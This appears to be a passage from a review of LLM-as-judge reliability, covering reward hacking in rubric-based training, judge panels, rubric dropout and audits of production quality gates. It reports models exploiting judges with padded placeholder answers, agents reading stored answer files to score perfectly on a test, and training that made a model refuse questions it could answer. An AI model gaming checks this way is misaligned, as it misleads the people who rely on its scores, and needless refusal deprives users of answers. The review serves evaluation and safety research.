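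The rubric experiments needed no such preparation, probably because answers that meet only part of a criterion are common. A small model trained for 300 steps will write many of them, even if it never discovers a bizarre trick.

### False fails that become refusals

A judge that is too strict can also train the wrong behavior into a model. Yue and Vance trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. They set a strict threshold to discourage guessing.

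The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 other former capitals it had previously named correctly. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had taught it to withhold answers it could still give.

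In another test, the researchers used a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers. The model refused 5% of questions about the other former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate looked much the same as with an equally strict grader that made random errors, so a team would have to check results by type of question to notice the loss.

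### Panels as the training judge

A panel can be harder to exploit than a single judge, because an answer has to pass several judges at once, but only if the judges make different mistakes. Yue and Vance also tried a majority vote of five judges on the former capitals. The panel rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers, and the two models trained with it then refused to answer for 85% and 95% of the other capitals they had known.

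Afrin and Shihab calculate that when J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of r, averaging their scores is equivalent to averaging the scores of J / (1 + (J − 1)r) independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation never raises that number above two. Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error all the judges share can't be detected from the judges' scores alone.

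Voting can even make a panel less reliable. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight judges. Suppose voting raises the pass rate from 80% to 95% for good answers and from 20% to 30% for bad ones. The pass rate for bad answers rises proportionally more, so a smaller share of the passed answers will be good. Iyengar found that this happened with real judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA's science questions.

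*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average verdict of four models as the reward for solving school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

Liu and colleagues got better results by accounting for disagreement between judges. A model trained on the average of two judges' scores reached 0.307 on HealthBench, between the 0.296 and 0.338 it reached with each judge alone. When they ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, the result rose to 0.347. Their best version, which also gave more weight to the more confident judge, reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best of five single judges.

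GPT-4o-mini graded that test and was also one of the training judges, so part of the gain may reflect its preferences. On GPQA Diamond, which has fixed answers, the best panel scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference of less than one question on the half of the test used. There is little evidence that ignoring disputed answers improves real quality, though the approach looks sensible.

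### Changing the rubric at every step

Rubric Dropout, published in August 2026, makes the training target less predictable by removing a random share of the criteria at each training step before computing the reward. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only when that criterion is kept.

Yang, Guo and colleagues report these reference scores for Qwen3-8B. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600:

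| Test | Best score without dropout | Late average without dropout | Late average, 30% removed | Late average, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

The seven-point gain in science is large, but dropout only slowed the decline. The science score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed.

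The medical gains are less convincing. The largest was for a model with 4 billion parameters, whose score rose from 23.2 to 26.2. That gain disappeared in a second run with the same settings, where dropout scored 23.1. Nearly all the other results come from a single run.

Removing similar criteria together seems to work a little better. If two criteria both require a clear structure, dropping only one means the other still rewards the same trick. This version scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher in the reported comparisons, but the 2.8 is relative to the weaker of those two medical runs.

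The table also suggests that stopping training earlier would be a simpler remedy. The best science score without dropout was ten points higher than the late average with dropout. To find out when to stop, a team has to keep paying for a reference judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a signal that takes less compute. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to a good, rubric-guided answer with and without the rubric in its context. In all four main runs, the two probabilities were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. In medical runs with the weak judge, stopping training at that point would have left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its peak, while stopping at the training judge's peak would have left it 0.45–1.81% below. These losses are small, so the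 panel's score in these runs mostly stalled and did not collapse.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find a rubric's gaps before a model in training can exploit them. In their system, RubricArmor, a language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but is still bad. The same model, working in separate roles, then confirms the fault and revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also puts it in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location.

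The first test measured how often the rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score. RubricArmor averaged 77.09% over nine test sets, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model had written in a single attempt. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain didn't come from longer checklists.

They then trained three small models with the different rubrics. RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 measures, sometimes narrowly. On a version of the AlpacaEval 2.0 chatbot test that corrects for response length, Qwen2.5-3B won 24.3% of comparisons when trained with RubricArmor and 22.8% with the next-best method. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 42.4% and 42.2%.

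Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking. It is indirect because better final scores could also come from rubrics that describe good answers more accurately. To separate the two explanations, they would have to track the proxy and reference scores throughout training, as the dropout study did.

### When the reference is another model

In most of the rubric experiments, the evidence that answers got worse comes from another language model's scores. A drop in these reference scores could mean only that this model and the training judge grade by different standards.

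Yang, Guo and colleagues reply that a fixed bias in the reference judge would move its whole curve up or down, but wouldn't make the curve fall while the proxy score rose. They concede that a judge whose errors change along with the answers could produce this pattern, so they also looked at the answers themselves. Late in training without dropout, many answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

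The May study relies on its panel's agreement with human experts, and the researchers treat the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. But the experts had graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which had been trained against these judges. The panel's accuracy on those answers is therefore weaker evidence of its accuracy on answers from a model trained to score well with a judge. The same limit applies to the training judge's accuracy.

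Afrin and Shihab point out that random errors in a single reference judge look exactly like an error that all the training judges share, and so can make a panel seem more flawed than it is. They recommend using two references of different kinds, such as an exact check and a separate judge.

The best response to the objection comes from tasks with known answers. Lyu and colleagues used a rule-based checker that matched a manual review on 195 of 200 answers, and the school mathematics problems also had fixed solutions. In both cases, training raised the reward for wrong answers, which differences in taste can't explain. The effect is probably also real for open-ended medical and science questions, but its size is much less certain. Neither the May study nor the dropout study reports human grades for the trained models' answers, so the 65% rate of mistaken passes and the 44-point gap measure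 how much language models disagreed with one another.

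## Records from deployed quality gates

A company that runs a judge on its own product sees things that laboratory tests leave out, such as staff complaints, unexpected model upgrades and faults in the surrounding software. But the company also decides what to publish and usually checks its own work, so it is important to know who labelled which outputs.

### MagicSchool's false flags

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners, student chatbots and writing feedback. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges, or "evaluators", that check the tools' answers. Each looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, giving away the answer or stopping mid-sentence. The evaluators run after the model has answered, and a fail goes to an analyst without blocking anything, so they aren't runtime gates. Their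 results also inform launch decisions. A separate system moderates conversations in real time.

The analysts were getting far more flags than they could use. In six months the evaluators made 2.5 million checks and recorded about 140,000 failures. A second language model re-examined every failure and didn't corroborate 94% of them. Those 94% weren't necessarily mistakes, because a second judge that passed everything would have corroborated none of the failures. The second model also checked only failures, so it couldn't find false passes.

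In a less ambiguous episode, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team found that only the measurement had changed. A release gate that relied on this judge would have blocked almost any new version, good or bad.

### Repeated runs, new judge models and softer rubrics

The first of MagicSchool's three changes was to run the same judge up to five times on a case and fail the case only if every run failed it. The runs stop at the first pass, so most cases need little more than a single run. Cases with split verdicts go on a lower-priority list.

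This rule reduces false fails but increases false passes. If a judge catches a certain bad answer 90% of the time and its runs are independent, all five runs will catch it only 59% of the time. Real runs are correlated, so both effects should be smaller.

The second change was to choose a judge model for each evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 now runs 12 evaluators, mostly those for tone, writing and teaching. GPT-5.4 runs eight, including the mathematics check, and Claude Haiku 4.5 runs one.

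The third was to soften the rubrics with standard edits. Ten rubrics now include an instruction to pass an answer if the violation is a matter of opinion. Six require the failure to dominate the answer, so one instance isn't enough. Eleven require the judge to assess the answer as a whole, where previously any item on a checklist could fail it.

The team measured the effect on 2,482 invented questions, all answered by Claude Sonnet 4.5:

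| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Answers with at least one flag | 2,086 | 72 |

The improvement is large but uneven. Of the 43 real failures, 30 were malformed or cut-off answers, which two evaluators found with no false flags. The other 19 evaluators raised 58 flags, of which only 13 (22%) were real. Most of the old flags had little to do with safety. The two evaluators for shallow answers and AI-sounding prose produced 61% of them. Flags from the four evaluators that MagicSchool classes as critical fell from 103 to 10.

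### Better measurement or a lower standard

A judge can flag fewer answers because it makes fewer mistakes or because the rubric is more lenient, and MagicSchool changed both at once. Its old sycophancy rubric could fail an answer for three phrases of excessive praise. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must be obvious on a first reading and crowd out the teaching. An answer with four such phrases could therefore fail under the old rubric but not under the new one.

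The new rule may well be better, since the old one failed warm answers that also gave specific corrections. But if the people who audited the old flags had the new definitions in mind, some of those flags were counted as false only because the definition had changed.

The published figures give a rough idea of how much the softening mattered. Flags fell 75%, from 186 to 46, for the four evaluators that received none of the three softening edits, and 99%, from 3,816 to 42, for the other 17. This isn't a clean experiment, because the groups differ in other ways and the team also made some rubrics stricter in places. But the result fits what Rohlfs and colleagues saw when they kept the rubrics fixed for three critical evaluators and went from one run to three, which cut flags by about 40%. Their records also suggest that rubric changes were the main cause of the overall gain.

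Some of the improvement looks like better measurement. The mathematics evaluator used to catch 73% of a set of severe errors and now catches all of them. The whole suite found 43 real failures, up from 24 on the same answers. Either the old judges missed at least 19 real failures, or the old audit wrongly dismissed some.

### Severe cases, and who checked the flags

To check that softer rubrics still caught serious problems, the team wrote 570 examples of obvious failure, with 12 to 79 for each evaluator. The final versions caught them all, but an evaluator that catches all 12 of its examples could still have a miss rate of about a quarter. The team also used these examples to choose the final versions. It rejected one safety rubric because it passed an answer that ignored a student's "I can't take this anymore". Critical evaluators had to catch every example to qualify, so the selection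 process guaranteed their 100% scores.

The team left borderline cases out of the set. An instruction to pass anything that is a matter of opinion affects those cases most, so the set can't show how many moderate failures now get through.

People reviewed all 88 new flags by hand, but only some of the 4,002 old ones. Fixed rules first dismissed old flags that were common false alarms or whose verdicts contradicted their own reasoning, and people assessed the rest. Nobody labelled the whole benchmark, so the evaluators' sensitivity and specificity are unknown. The team had also tuned the evaluators on that benchmark, so the results probably overstate their accuracy.

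Five more evaluators, which check whether answers follow instructions, aren't in the totals because the changes didn't work well enough. Their best versions still flagged between 2% and 21% of answers.

### A similar problem, with human labels

Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) faced the same complaint in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* and collected the labels that MagicSchool lacks. Their system turns questions about telecom customers into database queries, and a judge decides whether each query matches the question. The audit began when analysts noticed that the judge's reasons for rejecting queries were often unsound.

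Two of the paper's authors labelled 234 queries, drawn mainly from those the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had flagged. The judge had failed 148 of the 192 good queries and passed six of the 42 bad ones, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.04. On 200 queries chosen at random, kappa was 0.42. The first sample makes the judge look worse than it was in ordinary use because they deliberately oversampled flagged queries.

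About two-thirds of the false fails had the same cause. The results preview given to the judge included codes such as "E" and "z", and the judge failed the query because it treated only A to D as valid. The other codes were legitimate, and the question didn't require excluding them.

The team told the judge to flag a query only if it could point to a specific requirement the query had broken. False fails fell from 77% to 7%, but false passes rose from 14% to 74%. MagicSchool's softer rubrics contain a similar instruction. Its judges are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini, so the increase in false passes there may be far smaller, but a count of flags alone wouldn't show it.

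Replacing the judge worked better. With the same prompt and labels, the freely downloadable Qwen3.6-27B reached a kappa of 0.72 on the first sample and 0.94 on the random one. Only the judge changed, so this is strictly an improvement in measurement. An outside annotator who hadn't seen Liu and colleagues' labels agreed with them on 95.7% of the 234 queries. The team now repeats the audit whenever the database's structure or the judge model changes.

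### A release gate over 38 runs

Maiorano built a release gate for a marketing assistant, with five thresholds partly based on earlier results. The gate ran 38 times in four weeks, rejecting the first two builds and promoting the other 36. In the two rejected builds, only half of the answers that needed a source showed one, which was below the 56% cut-off for outright rejection.

The other four thresholds never blocked a build. The score for keeping track of the conversation was 100% in all 38 runs. The safety score varied only with the question set. It was 97% in all nine runs with the 59-question set, 98% in all four with the 88-question set, and 96% in all eight with the 106-question set. Safety may really have stayed the same, but neither score could help the team choose between builds.

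Task success never fell below 91.5%, and the threshold was 80%, so a build could have become much worse and still passed. The success rate declined slightly as the question set grew from 59 to 133 questions. Maiorano attributes the decline to harder questions, which is plausible, but nobody ran a fixed set throughout to check.

The paper also reports that no promoted build was later rolled back. Only the same gate could have triggered a rollback, so this isn't independent evidence that the promoted builds were good. The record does show that the gate caught a serious citation fault that ordinary software tests would have missed.

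### The blind check of 60 cases

Maiorano then asked two people, neither of them a co-author, to judge 60 answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same answers. The gate had passed 40 of them and failed 20. The counts for the two people follow from the published agreement rates and kappas:

| Reviewer | Accepted, of 40 the gate passed | Accepted, of 20 the gate failed | Kappa with the gate |
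|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 34 (85%) | 14 (70%) | 0.167 |
| Second person | 36 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 (78%) | 13 (65%) | 0.132 |

The second person accepted the same share of the answers the gate had passed as of those it had failed, so the gate's verdict did not predict which answers that person would accept. The first person was somewhat more likely to accept answers the gate had passed, but with so few cases that difference could easily be chance.

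Maiorano attributes the low agreement to the gate and the reviewers looking at different things. Of the 20 failed answers, 16 had taken too long, and four had gone through the wrong part of the system or had a fault in how the software extracted the measurements. A reader can't see these problems in the text, so would naturally accept many of the answers. On this view, the low agreement shows that the two checks complement each other.

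This explains the 20 failures well, because slow answers are a problem for users but a reader can't notice the delay. It doesn't explain why the gate passed answers that the reviewers rejected. The two people rejected six and four of the 40, and Gemini rejected nine, for problems such as invented product features and answers that broke off. The gate's task-success measure was supposed to catch unhelpful answers.

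None of the 20 failures in the sample was for bad content, so the check doesn't show that the gate can catch it. If the sample is typical, "task success" mostly recorded whether the answer arrived on time, which the gate already measured separately.

The two people agreed at a kappa of only 0.359, so no gate could have matched both closely. If their acceptance rates held for all the answers the gate passed, roughly 85–90% of those answers would be acceptable. That is above the 80% threshold but well below the gate's reported average success rate of 97.9%.

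### Prompts that improve themselves

A judge can also steer automatic prompt changes in the wrong direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes production systems for contract review, legal compliance and code quality in which one model rewrites a prompt, a judge scores the results, and software keeps the higher-scoring version. The model's weights stay the same, but the process selects for whatever the judge scores well, much as training does.

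In the code-quality work, Wahi's team tuned the judge's own prompt. The judge rated codebases from 1 to 5, and the team revised the prompt on 15 of them until the judge's rating matched the reference score exactly 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 codebases, the same prompt produced an exact match 51.9% of the time.

The judge had probably been fitted to the 15 tuning cases, but the source of the labels also changed. Senior engineers had scored only those 15, and a model tuned to imitate the engineers had scored the other 39. If the judge still matched 12 of the original 15 (80%), it matched 16 of the other 39 (41%). Some of that gap may come from the labelling model's mistakes. Wahi discloses how the labels were made and calls it a real weakness.

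The team tried six versions of the judge's prompt. Four rewrites of the rubric didn't help, but asking the judge for its reasons before the score raised agreement from 42.6% (23 codebases) to 51.9% (28 codebases). The first version had matched on 25. The change is easy to try, but a gain of three codebases over the first version, measured once, is weak evidence that it works better than a good rubric.

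The most useful parts of the paper are the individual failures:

- The rewriting model replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the software entered a default score of 3 for everything. The 3s happened to be closer to the reference scores than the old ratings, and the software promoted the empty prompt.
- A data fault marked a contract without required tax clauses as compliant. The system then deleted its correct rules about tax clauses in order to match the label.
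- Agents with access to files found the stored answers and scored 47 out of 47 on a contract test. Without that access, the score was 68.1%.

The third problem came to light by accident, through a test case that wrongly required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. An agent doing the analysis honestly would have failed this case, but the cheating agents passed it. The team now deliberately includes impossible cases and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate.

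It also uses simple software checks that no judge can overrule. In about 50 rounds of changes, the safeguards intervened 13 times. Six of those interventions reversed changes that a reviewing model had approved but that lowered the test score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The 13 also include the placeholder incident, which Wahi says elsewhere only a human audit caught, so the count may be slightly too high.

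### What a company's own report can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a vendor's upgrade can suddenly break a judge model, or that an automated search can select an empty rubric. Published cases don't show how often such things happen, because companies choose which ones to publish and rarely have a comparison group. A team whose gate failed badly also has little reason to write a paper about it.

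The people who built these systems also wrote the reports, and in most cases they or their colleagues supplied the labels:

| Report | What people labelled | Who labelled it |
|---|---|---|
| Rohlfs and colleagues | 88 new flags and some of the 4,002 old ones | The company's team |
| Liu and colleagues | 234 mostly flagged queries and 200 random ones | Two authors, plus an outsider for the 234 |
| Maiorano | 60 answers | Two people who weren't co-authors |
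| Wahi | 15 of 54 codebases, and the contract clauses | Senior engineers and contract reviewers |

MagicSchool benefits if schools believe its products are well monitored, and outsiders can't repeat its test because it treats the full rubrics as a trade secret. Maiorano declares no competing interests but designed the gate and analysed its results. None of this makes the reports wrong, but admissions that weaken an author's own case, such as Wahi's account of the labels, deserve more trust. MagicSchool's statement that 99.4% of its old flags were false is less of a concession, because it also makes the improvement look larger.

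Random samples of passed outputs would add the most to these reports. Without them, a company can show that its analysts waste less time, but not how many bad answers they no longer see. Liu and colleagues had a random sample of 200, so their claim about the replacement judge is the best supported of the four.

### Drift after a model upgrade

Newer judge models can be stricter or more lenient than the versions they replace, so MagicSchool's one-day collapse may not reflect a general trend toward strictness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of the same models scored the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4.

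Mistral-Small 3.2 wrote specific comments about each proposal but gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If a team had used the scores to choose the best 30% of proposals, upgrading from version 3.1 would have changed 59% of the selection. The model didn't have this problem when it reviewed code, so a test on one task can miss a failure on another.

Zhang and Yang suggest that a team make about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before it starts using a new judge. If all the scores have shifted by a similar amount, the team can adjust the pass mark. If the examples now rank in a different order, it has to score everything again, and if the scores have bunched together, it shouldn't use the new judge.

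A small set can understate the change, though. The two GPT versions put 12.5% of the fixed examples on opposite sides of the cut-off, but 33% of the larger pool.

A company may also need to monitor continuously for unannounced upgrades to the judge model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a set of human-labelled outputs and regularly rescoring them with the current judge. Because these outputs never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge, not the product. In a test that switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product.

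A common statistical test checks for a change after every new result and allows a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. Those risks add up, and Li found that this approach raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed. Li's method limits the total risk over the whole monitoring period.

Testing a judge on fixed examples can't detect every kind of drift. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose its agreement with people when users start asking different questions. The judge would still do well on the old examples, so a team also needs fresh labels from current traffic.

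### When the judge doesn't receive the evidence

A judge can give a verdict on material it never received. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, found this in a research system that assessed AI agents step by step. An agent's step often consists only of a command to another program. The software that prepared the records for the judge copied each step's text but left out its commands, so 53 of the 60 assessed steps were blank.

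Two checking programs had approved the records, but the files had been incomplete from the start. Their digital fingerprints matched, which only proved that nobody had altered the files since they were made.

Claude Opus 5 declined to give a verdict at least once on every blank step, though it didn't identify the missing commands. The other four judges often gave verdicts anyway. Of the 27 blank steps that were correct, they each marked between 7 and 22 as errors. A runtime gate with the same fault could reject good work without anyone noticing that the judge had nothing to read. If the gate treated an abstention as a pass, it could also let bad work through.

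The omission also distorted a research finding. The system was meant to test whether judges find more errors when they can see what happened after a step. For Claude Opus 5, later context added 13 more error flags on bad steps than on good ones when the commands were missing, but two more when they were restored.

Xia and colleagues recommend putting a test case's important content in a structured field, running the case through the whole system, and checking that the content reaches the judge. They also recommend that a failed check stop every later step, and that software verify the exact file the judge reads. The controls they added stopped 18 of 19 planted faults, and the remaining one had no effect. They knew the code when they wrote those faults, and they chose this system because they had already found the omission, so the study can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

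Companies sometimes deliberately limit what a judge reads. Many of MagicSchool's evaluators read only the answer, which lowers the cost and avoids overloading the judge. This is enough to catch an answer that stops mid-sentence, but an answer that overlooks a student's mention of self-harm can look fine unless the judge also reads what the student wrote. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tests this kind of gap by comparing judges with and without the source or instructions that an answer must respect.

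In the database system, by contrast, removing the preview of results raised GPT-4o-mini's kappa from 0.04 to 0.37, because the judge could no longer flag codes it had misinterpreted. But the judge then missed 60% of the bad queries, up from 14%, so the team still had to replace it.
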